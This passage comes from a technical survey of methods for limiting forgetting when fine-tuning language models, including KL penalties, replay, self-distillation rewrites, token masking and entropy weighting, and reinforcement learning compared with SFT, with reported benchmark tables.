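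Penalising changes on the new task's examples can work, but it doesn't reliably protect unrelated abilities. In the comparison described in the previous section, Shi and colleagues got far better results by penalising changes on answers to general requests. General replay text is therefore the safer default. A light penalty on task inputs is worth trying when the main concern is preserving facts close to the new ones, or when there is no suitable replay text.

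#### A small set for one behaviour

Sometimes a developer cares about one behaviour in particular, such as refusing a certain kind of request, and can collect a few hundred prompts that elicit it. Mixed into 10,000 general examples, 300 such prompts would make up only about 3% of the replay loss. Giving them their own term fixes this:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{general}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{chosen}}$$

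Repeating a small set of replay prompts many times may teach the model to match the reference on those exact prompts while its behaviour on similar ones still changes. The developer should keep some prompts out of training to check for this.

A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. If the reference model refuses 90% of the harmful requests in the set, the penalty pushes the fine-tuned model toward refusing 90% as well. A developer who wants 100% should use a hard-target loss on refusals, which teaches new behaviour instead of preserving the old.

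### Setting the weight

Published weights range from 0.001 to 10, partly because the same weight can have different effects in different implementations. If one program sums the KL over the tokens of a 500-token answer and another averages it, the first penalty is 500 times larger. Temperature also changes the effect. The loss that Kaplan and colleagues used includes a factor of the temperature squared, and at a temperature of 0.5 its gradient is half the difference between the two sharpened distributions. A weight copied from a paper is only a starting point unless the code computes the loss in the same way.

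If losses are averaged over tokens, a sensible first search would cover λ = 0.1, 1 and 10 on general replay text, and 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the task's own examples. It should include a run with λ = 0 to show how much the model learns and forgets without a penalty. The developer should also track the KL divergence on replay text kept out of training, which helps distinguish a badly chosen weight from badly chosen text.

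| What the run shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The new task improves much less than with λ = 0, while other scores hardly move | Weight too high | Lower λ, or train for longer |
| Other scores fall almost as far as with λ = 0, and held-out KL keeps rising | Weight too low | Raise λ |
| KL is low on the replay text used in training but rises on held-out replay text | Too little replay text | Add fresh text |
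| Held-out KL stays low, but one ability still declines | Replay text lacks that ability | Add prompts for it |

Too high a weight can make the model much less accurate on the task it is being trained on. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), raising the weight from 0.5 to 5 cut misaligned answers from 26% to 4% but increased the loss of accuracy on that task from 0.7 to 12.3 points.

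Another option is to set an acceptable amount of drift as the target and let the program adjust the weight. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes such a controller from early reinforcement learning on language models. It changed the weight by up to 2% per update, raising it when KL was above the target and lowering it when KL was below. Lambert notes that later reinforcement-learning recipes mostly use a small fixed weight or no penalty. For SFT, a few runs with fixed weights are simpler and show the trade-off directly.

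### Batch share and computing cost

If the program averages the new-task and replay losses separately, λ sets the strength of replay, and the size of the replay batch mainly affects the noise. The quarter-size replay batch that Marek and colleagues used is a reasonable start. If the program instead mixes both kinds of text into one batch and averages a single hard-target loss, the share of replay tokens p sets the weight:

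$$\lambda=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A replay share of 20% then corresponds to λ = 0.25, and λ = 10 would require a share of 91%. Separate losses are therefore more practical for strong replay.

The KL penalty requires an extra forward pass through the reference model, but no backward pass. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward one. By that rule, hard-target replay with a quarter-size batch adds 25% to the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. Using a KL penalty on the same text instead of hard targets raises this only slightly, to 33%.

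Memory can be a bigger problem. Full fine-tuning needs a second copy of the model's weights as the reference. LoRA needs only one copy, because the same weights can be run with the adapter switched off to get the reference probabilities. The probabilities also take up memory, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens requires 150,000 of them per model at each position. Li and colleagues avoid holding them all at once by computing the exact KL for a few positions at a time.

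A developer can also run the reference model once, before training, and store its predictions. Storing every probability at two bytes each would take about 3 terabytes for 10 million tokens of replay text, but most of the probabilities are unnecessary. Kaplan and colleagues kept only the 76 most probable tokens at each position, which held over 90% of the probability, and found about the same protection as with the full vocabulary. Keeping 76 random tokens gave no protection. Storing the top 76 for the same text would take less than 5 gigabytes at six bytes per entry.

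## Rewriting the new task's answers in the model's own words

Replay and KL penalties counteract the damage done by training on the new task's answers. A developer can also change the answers so that they do less damage. Many tokens in a human-written answer have little to do with the skill it teaches and instead reflect the writer's taste in openings, phrasing and layout. A model that would have written the answer differently gives these tokens low probabilities, and the hard-target loss produces the largest gradients on them. The model therefore learns the writer's habits along with the task, and its answers to unrelated questions may change too.

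Perplexity is the usual measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. For a text of N tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big)$$

For a single token this is 1/p, so a token with a probability of 0.05 has a perplexity of 20. Suppose a company teaches its chat model some facts about the company, and one training answer reads "The office sits in Leeds." With invented probabilities, the model might see it like this:

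| Token | Probability | Perplexity | Push on the token's score (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| office | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| sits | 0.02 | 50 | 0.98 |
| in | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Leeds | 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 |
| . | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

The whole sentence has a perplexity of about 3.8, and two tokens, "sits" and "Leeds", account for about two thirds of the push on the model's weights. "Leeds" is the fact the company wants to teach, but "sits" is only a choice of words, because the model would have written "is". Rewording the answer as "The office is in Leeds." removes the unexpected verb and keeps the fact.

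### Rewriting self-distillation

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the model do this rewording itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Show the model the question together with the original answer, which the prompt calls a reference answer, and ask for its own response.
2. Check the response. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the original one.
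3. Keep the response if it passes, and otherwise fall back on the original answer.
4. Fine-tune on the questions and the chosen answers with the ordinary hard-target loss. The reference answer no longer appears in the prompt.

They tested it mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which they trained with LoRA. The table shows the results, in per cent, after training on function calls (OpenFunctions) and on school mathematics (GSM8K). The last row gives the share of answers GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

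| Test | Before | Function calls, original answers | Function calls, rewritten | Mathematics, original answers | Mathematics, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Mathematics | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 13.4 | 9.8 | 15.2 | 12.2 | 14.6 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 99.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| The same, with a jailbreak suffix | 88.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
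| Helpfulness | 66.0 | 35.5 | 67.7 | 23.4 | 66.7 |

The model learned the new tasks at least as well from rewritten answers. The advantage on function calls is two questions out of 112, so it could be luck, but the difference in helpfulness is far too large to be luck. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed with either kind of answer. Training on the original answers therefore mostly damaged the way the model answers, as the explanation from style predicts.

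Safety recovered less completely. Even with rewritten answers, about a third of jailbreak attempts still succeeded after mathematics training. The tests identified safe answers by keyword and did not check for over-refusal, so the rise from 88.9% to 94.4% after training on function calls may not be an improvement. The benefit was clearest with Dolly, a public instruction dataset, where the jailbreak safety score fell to 26.5% with the original answers but only to 72.7% with rewritten ones.

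Yang and colleagues also found that as the share of rewritten answers in the training data rose, the weights changed less and scores on the other tests improved. The benefit was smaller for a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Training it on the original function-calling answers lowered its mathematics score from 81.6% to 77.8%, while training it on rewritten answers lowered the score to 79.5%. The model produced all the rewritten answers before training, and the next section explains why such data can still cause forgetting.

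Later work has mostly tried to improve the rewrites. *RAFT* (2026) filters them for meaning and uses several models to choose among candidate answers, while *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a rewriting agent with reinforcement learning.

### Masking the surprising tokens

If unlikely tokens cause the damage, a developer could leave the answers as they are and skip those tokens in the loss. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested this. The reference model reads each answer once before training, and the loss then counts only tokens whose perplexity is at most a threshold τ:

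$$L_{\text{mask}}=-\sum_{t:\;1/p_0(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\le\,\tau}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The default threshold of 2.5 removes tokens with a probability below 0.4, which made up about a fifth to a quarter of the total. In the example sentence, it removes "sits" and "Leeds". The model still reads both words as context, but it learns to predict only "The", "office", "in" and the full stop. The perplexity of these four tokens is about 1.3.

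The study compared four kinds of training answer: human-written answers, the same answers with masking, rewrites, and correct answers the model had generated itself in up to 32 attempts. On the programming dataset MBPP, the human answers had an average perplexity of 4.83 under Llama 3 8B, the rewrites 1.69 and the model's own answers 1.16. The table shows the percentage change in the target score, followed by the average change on other tasks.

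| Training answers | Gemma 2 2B, code | Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, code | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | −21.8, −38.2 | −22.8, −36.7 | −2.2, −34.7 | −17.8, −14.1 |
| Rewritten | −4.7, −3.2 | −28.8, −14.1 | −9.6, −5.3 | 4.8, −1.1 |
| Model's own, correct | 5.7, −8.1 | 9.1, −1.7 | 1.6, 3.1 | 9.6, 0.3 |
| Human-written, masked | 0.0, 0.4 | 7.8, −2.9 | 3.2, −0.2 | 6.4, −0.3 |

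Masking protected the other tasks about as well as training on the model's own answers did, with much less computation. For Llama on the programming data, computing the mask took under five minutes of GPU time, rewriting took 37 minutes, and sampling and filtering the model's own answers took almost 17 hours.

However, the baseline in this comparison is weak. Training on human answers made every model worse at the task it was being trained on, which suggests that the settings were badly chosen. When Wu and colleagues lowered the learning rate for Llama by a factor of 200, ordinary training on the programming data improved the target score by 1.3% and lowered scores on other tasks by only 1.6%. Masking was still better at that rate, improving the target score by 2.2% and the other scores by 1.4%, but most of the difference had gone.

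Their control experiment raises another doubt, because surprise can't explain why masking easy tokens also helped so much. Without masking, Gemma had a 38.2% performance loss on other tasks. Masking the most surprising quarter of the tokens eliminated this loss, but masking a random quarter also reduced it to 8.6%, and masking the least surprising quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Surprising tokens do seem to matter most, since masking only those with a probability below 0.001, about 6% of the total, cut the loss to 2.9%.

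### When the surprising tokens are the new knowledge

Masking "Leeds" protects the model because it keeps the model from learning where the office is. Losing that information matters little in school mathematics, where an instruction-tuned model already knows most of the steps, but it matters much more in subjects the model hardly knows. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to translate Amharic, a language it could barely read. Ordinary SFT raised its score on the translation measure COMET from 45.6 to 71.5. When they masked the most surprising 15% of tokens, the score rose only to 65.9.

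With an 8-billion-parameter model and Spanish, the model learned less with masking than with ordinary SFT. Its average on general tests also fell further, from 66.8 to 53.0, compared with 55.8 after ordinary SFT. The two experiments differed in model size, data and translation directions, so it is unclear why masking stopped helping.

*MixSD* (2026) keeps the new fact in each training answer and aims to keep the rest close to what the original model would write. Two copies of the original model generate the answer one token at a time. The first copy's prompt contains the question and the correct answer, while the second's contains only the question. At each position, the program takes the first copy's token with probability 1 − m and the second copy's with probability m, and both copies continue from the text so far. With m = 0, this is essentially rewriting self-distillation. With a higher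 m, more of the answer is what the model would have written without being given the correct answer. The second copy sometimes supplies a wrong name, so a program checks each answer, retries up to ten times and discards the example if every retry fails.

The study tested the method on Qwen3 models with facts about invented people, places and organisations. The table gives the percentage of facts learned, followed by the average score on five general tests of mathematics, code and knowledge.

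| Training answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 56.5 | 0, 82.6 | 0, 72.2 |
| Original | 99, 14.3 | 100, 43.2 | 100, 46.1 |
| Mixed, m = 0 | 96, 8.6 | 99, 76.4 | 100, 66.7 |
| Mixed, m = 0.3 | 100, 39.9 | 94, 74.3 | 99, 70.0 |
| Mixed, m = 0.5 | 97, 40.3 | 89, 77.5 | 97, 72.4 |
| Mixed, m = 0.7 | 71, 36.1 | 85, 79.9 | 73, 70.8 |

Pure rewriting was enough for the two larger models to keep most of their general ability. The smallest model forgot more with pure rewriting than with the original answers, but mixing helped it considerably. Too much mixing slowed learning in all three models. In most of its tests, *MixSD* also preserved more than on-policy self-distillation, which the next section covers.

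The original answers were short and followed a template, and the damaged models often answered other questions in the same way. After training on a larger set of invented facts, the smallest model got almost every question on the knowledge test MMLU wrong. About half of its wrong answers named something from the invented world, and nearly all the rest contained no reasoning. With mixing, most errors were again ordinary mistakes.

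Mixing hardly reduces the number of surprising tokens, but it surrounds them with text that the model predicts easily. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the original answers contained 1,027 tokens with a probability below about 0.03%, or 42% of the total. With m = 0.3 there were still 959, but they made up only 5% because the answers were about seven times longer. Most of the surprising words in the original answers also reappear in the mixed ones. This fits the idea that a model can learn an unlikely name without forgetting earlier behaviour if the rest of the answer is close to its own wording. However, the share of surprising tokens doesn't fully explain forgetting, since pure rewriting also lowered that share in the smallest model without reducing forgetting.

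Across about 40 checkpoints of each model, the distance the weights moved was also a poor predictor of forgetting. A better predictor was whether the changes fell on weights to which the original model's predictions were especially sensitive.

Real facts were harder to teach this way. On 4,326 questions from the factual test SimpleQA, ordinary training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 3.4% to 18.8%, while mixing with m = 0.3 raised it only to 10.5%. General ability fell to 26.6% after ordinary training and to 76.2% after mixing, but mixing's accuracy gain was less than half as large. A fair comparison would include ordinary training stopped at 10.5% accuracy. Discarding the questions for which every retry failed may have removed some of the facts the model most needed to learn.

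### Weighting tokens by entropy

Probability alone does not distinguish "sits" from "Leeds", because both are unlikely. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate them by the entropy of the model's prediction, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.98, entropy is low and "sits" contradicts a confident prediction. "Leeds" does not if the model spreads probability evenly over 20 cities, because entropy is then high. Diao and colleagues call an unlikely token in a low-entropy position a confident conflict, and they attribute most forgetting to these conflicts.

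Their remedy multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$L=-\sum_t \frac{H_t^{\text{top-}20}}{\log 20}\,\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

In the example, "sits" gets a weight of about 0.03 and "Leeds" a weight of 1. The training program computes the entropy from the current model, so these weights change during training. The table shows results for five combinations of model and task.

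| Model and new task | Target: before, SFT, weighted | General tests: before, SFT, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 68.3, 69.4, 69.3 | 81.1, 76.5, 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 43.8, 66.5, 65.5 | 84.8, 81.6, 83.7 |
| GLM4 9B, mathematics | 34.5, 40.1, 39.4 | 76.6, 70.6, 72.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, medicine | 72.6, 73.6, 73.7 | 86.1, 81.3, 84.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, tool use | 60.5, 61.4, 60.8 | 81.1, 74.8, 77.5 |

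Weighting prevented between a third and four fifths of the loss of earlier performance. The 32-billion-parameter model is the most informative case because it had a lot to learn and still learned almost all of it, while three of the other runs gained about a point or less on the target task with either loss function. Dropping the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, instead of giving them less weight, lowered the first model's mathematics score to 65.6, below its starting score.

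The method fails when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose the office used to be in London, and the model gives "London" a probability of 0.95 and "Leeds" 0.05. "Leeds" is as unlikely as before, but its weight drops from 1 to about 0.07, so the model barely learns about the move. Diao and colleagues say their loss is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts and can preserve a model's confident errors. *MixSD* handled such corrections better. When it replaced facts the models already held, the two larger models learned about as many of the new facts as with ordinary training and kept over 90% of their general ability.

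Confident conflicts are also rare in some kinds of data. In a typical batch of Spanish translations, Scholz and colleagues found about 2,800 tokens with low entropy and 2,600 with low probability, but on average fewer than one with both. Entropy weighting still recovered 2 of the 11 points that ordinary SFT lost on general tests. But on instructions about the translation itself, such as a request for a formal tone, the model's average score fell from 71.1 to about 32 with ordinary SFT, masking and entropy weighting alike.

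A related scheme uses probability but favours the middle of the range. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, argue that reducing the weight of unlikely tokens often suppresses the very behaviour that the training should teach. They weight a token with current probability q by

$$w(q)=q\,\Big[\log\frac{0.93}{0.07}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\Big]_+$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. "Office" gets a weight of 1.29, "Leeds" 0.28 and "sits" 0.13. This gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than ordinary SFT on science questions and tool use, but it still gives very unlikely tokens little weight. When Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on long reasoning traces, whose format was new to it, ordinary SFT worked better. One pass of ordinary SFT followed by one of weighted training gave the best results on the hardest mathematics test. A developer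 teaching an unfamiliar format could use the same order, so that the model learns the format before the weighting begins.

### When the rewrite contains an error

Rewriting can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If the model already tends to answer that the office is in London, it may write "The office is in London" even when it is given the right answer. Checking perplexity will not catch the mistake, because the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Training on the rewritten answer would reinforce the error that the developer wanted to correct.

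Checking a rewrite's final answer catches only some errors, because a model can reach the right number by bad steps, particularly when it has seen the number in advance. Wu and colleagues removed rewrites with wrong final answers but did not check the working. Training on the rewritten solutions still lowered Gemma's mathematics score by 28.8%, more than training on the human-written ones did. Wu and colleagues did not establish that faulty working was the cause.

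The best way to handle a failed rewrite depends on why it failed. Yang and colleagues used the original answer instead, which keeps every example but brings back the unfamiliar wording. Discarding the example keeps the style consistent but tends to remove the examples the model understands least, which may be the most useful. A sensible compromise is to retry a few times and keep the original if the retries fail. An automatic check can run rewritten code, such as Verilog, against tests, or compare the names, numbers and dates in a factual answer with the original. Essays and advice have no such check, so someone has to read a sample of the rewrites next to the originals before training.

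## Training on answers the model produces during training

Rewritten answers match what the model was likely to produce before training. Each update changes the model, so late in a long run it may no longer be likely to produce those answers, which makes the data off-policy. On-policy training avoids this by having the model generate new answers throughout training. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule then grades each answer as a whole, while on-policy distillation uses a second model, the teacher, to grade every token.

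### Why the model stays close to where it started

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and the model also gives two wrong ones.

| Answer | Correct | Before | After reweighting | After copying B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | No | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest, A and B appear in the training data in their existing ratio of four to one, and the model moves towards the "reweighting" column. If the dataset contains only answer B, SFT moves the model towards the last column. The model ends up always correct in both cases, but its reverse KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.69 in the first and 2.30 in the second. If the dataset contained only a correct answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand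 attempts, the divergence would be 6.9.

*RL's Razor* proves that reweighting is the smallest change that makes the model always right. Write p for the model's current distribution, S for the set of correct answers and p(S) for the probability of giving one of them. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S)$$

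The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. A second proof extends this to a whole run of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, showing that the run converges to the always-correct distribution closest to the starting point. That proof assumes a geometry that neural networks generally lack, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a real run will converge this way.

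*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory, in which reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only the demonstrated ones. The damage from SFT therefore depends on the source of the demonstrations. In the paper's experiments, reasoning written by a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. On one hard science test, the Qwen model trained with SFT scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

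Reweighting a model's own answers also limits what it can learn. If the model always answers that the company's office is in London, it never samples the correct answer, "Leeds", so training never rewards that answer.

### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

The two losses look alike when written side by side:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad L_{\text{RL}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

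In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it trains on, and training weights each answer by its advantage, A. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, samples several answers to each question and sets each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. Training then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable.

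*RL's Razor* used GRPO and SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The SFT answers for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. GRPO used a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, with no KL penalty. The paper compares the best trade-offs each method achieved across dozens of models trained with different settings.

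With reinforcement learning, the average score on six general tests hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, the average fell. It fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large losses on the general tests. When the new task was chemistry or tool use, the largest losses came as the model approached its highest accuracy. Repeating the chemistry SFT with 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models gave much the same trade-off.

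*Retaining by Doing* tested four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the answers and a program removed the wrong ones. REINFORCE is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses the plain reward instead of an advantage. Each cell gives the gain on the target task, then the average drop across mathematics, two safety tests and the other two target tasks, in percentage points.

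| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
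| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Llama improved more than twice as much on Countdown with GRPO as with SFT, and GRPO did not reduce its performance elsewhere. In a separate test of ordinary chat, the original Llama model's answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This rate fell to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The SFT model had probably stopped answering in its usual way, since lost knowledge could hardly explain a score of zero. The comparison is less clear-cut for instruction following, where SFT led to more forgetting but also more learning.

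### What makes reinforcement learning forget less

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways at once. One is that it also learns from wrong answers, by making them less probable. *RL's Razor* separated this from the source of the answers by training on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model, during training | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
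| A fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE is SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh at each step. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct answer from the dataset to an incorrect one from another model. 1–0 REINFORCE preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Learning from incorrect answers therefore does not explain why GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, also reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model.

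*Retaining by Doing* ruled out two other explanations for GRPO's low forgetting. GRPO often includes a KL penalty towards the initial model, but removing it hardly changed the balance between the gain on the new task and the drop on other tasks, except when Llama models learned instruction following. GRPO's advantage estimate is not essential either, since REINFORCE also forgot little. However, REINFORCE sometimes learned little, as with Llama on Countdown, where it gained 7.5 points, and low forgetting is weak evidence in such cases. Its result with Qwen on the same task is more convincing, because it gained slightly more than SFT and forgot nothing.

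*Retaining by Doing* uses an example to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, although the usual description of the two KL directions suggests it should forget more. SFT minimises forward KL, which spreads probability over everything in the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, which tends to settle on one part of the target and ignore the rest. In the example, the target is a one-dimensional distribution with two bell curves, a large one for earlier abilities and a small one for the new task.

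If the model's distribution has a single peak that starts on the old task's peak, it has to move away from there to reach the new task's peak. By the time its overlap with the new peak had grown by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two peaks, training with reverse KL moved the spare one to the new task and left the old one largely intact. Training with forward KL, which used only samples from the new peak, also moved probability away from the old one, and the overlap there fell by 0.12. Language models have many behaviours, so the two-peak case is probably the better analogy. Even in that case, reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the spare peak had to move further.

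*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-hump model mathematically. SFT on new data alone has a single optimum, which gives the old hump no weight. If replay makes up a share p of the data, the old hump's optimal weight is p. Reverse KL preserves the old hump because its target includes that hump. The comparison with SFT on new data alone is therefore uneven, because that data doesn't include the old behaviour. In a real run, history questions and Verilog exercises are also separate prompts, and a reward for correct Verilog gives no information about history. The bell curves help illustrate the idea, but the four-objective test is much better evidence.

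### How fresh the answers need to be

Sampling new answers at every step is slow, so *Retaining by Doing* tried sampling them all from the model before training. It sampled five answers to each question and kept the correct ones. The table compares this method with SFT on the larger Llama's answers and with GRPO for the two smallest models. Each cell gives the drop in percentage points, then the forward KL divergence from the initial model on the target task.

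| Model and target task | Own initial answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | 6.9, 52.4 | 26.2, 61.1 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | 34.6, 39.3 | 28.9, 48.4 | 0.3, 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3, 796.7 | 24.2, 1,254.7 | −0.6, 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instruction following | 3.0, 25.0 | 6.2, 47.8 | 0.6, 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0, 3.0 | 11.9, 9.2 | 0.5, 0.4 |
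| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5, 896.1 | 29.5, 846.6 | 0.9, 34.9 |

Models trained on their own correct answers forgot more general knowledge than models trained on the larger Llama's answers. They moved well past the nearby target in the A-and-B example, which a model's own correct answers define in principle. The learning rate was probably part of the reason. A rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the models then failed to reach the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten passes over the data instead of two. The learning rate may also be why Wu and colleagues, who used different settings, found that training on a model's own correct answers did little damage.

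Sampling new answers at the start of each pass worked much better. Qwen models trained this way on instruction following and general knowledge matched or beat ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. The answers can therefore be somewhat out of date, as long as they roughly follow the model's changes during training.

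*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from Thinking Machines, the company behind the training service Tinker, gives a starker example of data going stale. The company sampled answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature 1 and trained the same model on them without filtering. The model already matches this data on average, so training should change nothing, but its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines suggests that each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution and so changes the model slightly, after which the remaining data is off-policy. The hard-target loss is again the source of this noise, and a KL penalty on the same text would avoid it.

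### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* argues that forgetting depends on the forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, whichever algorithm produced the change. This is a stronger claim than that on-policy training forgets less. If it is right, a developer could estimate forgetting during training by tracking this divergence, without testing earlier abilities.

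The best evidence comes from a small image classifier. It learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits, with any even digit accepted as the label for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. The team then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A single curve relating forward KL divergence to forgetting fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning runs with an R² of 0.96, accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL fitted nearly as well, at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. In the language models, the fit with forward KL was looser, at 0.71.

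Two further tests support the claim. The digit task is simple enough that the team could calculate which correct labels would change the classifier least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second test, SFT on the outputs of a classifier already trained with reinforcement learning matched that classifier's balance of learning and forgetting. The results suggest that the distribution the model ends up with is what matters, and that on-policy sampling is one way to reach a good one.

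*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker relationship. GRPO had both the smallest divergences and the smallest drops, as the theory predicts, but the correlation across all models, methods and tasks was only 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for about 27% of the variation. The two kinds of SFT often broke the pattern. When the small Llama model learned general knowledge, training on its own initial answers produced less divergence but more forgetting than training on the larger model's answers. Values from different tasks are even harder to compare. GRPO on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 with no drop, while the small Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks with a divergence of 3.0.

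Two other studies also found exceptions, though neither is a clean test. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept more of its earlier abilities after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even though its KL divergence was larger after reinforcement learning. However, they applied reinforcement learning to the SFT-trained model, and they measured KL on the old tasks. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared a deliberately stressful SFT run with on-policy distillation from the resulting model. Both models had drifted equally far by a different measure of distance, but the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95%.

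Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain why KL on the new task can mislead. If rewards on an old task vary by at most B and answers have at most H tokens, the average reward on that task can change by no more than

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}}$$

where D̄_old is the average forward KL per token, measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, 500-token answers and an average KL of 0.0001, accuracy can change by at most about 16 points. KL on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

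Their experiments also show that a model can forget a good deal during reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO, average accuracy on these tasks was 59.3% immediately after training on each one and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The average on eleven general tests fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with SFT.

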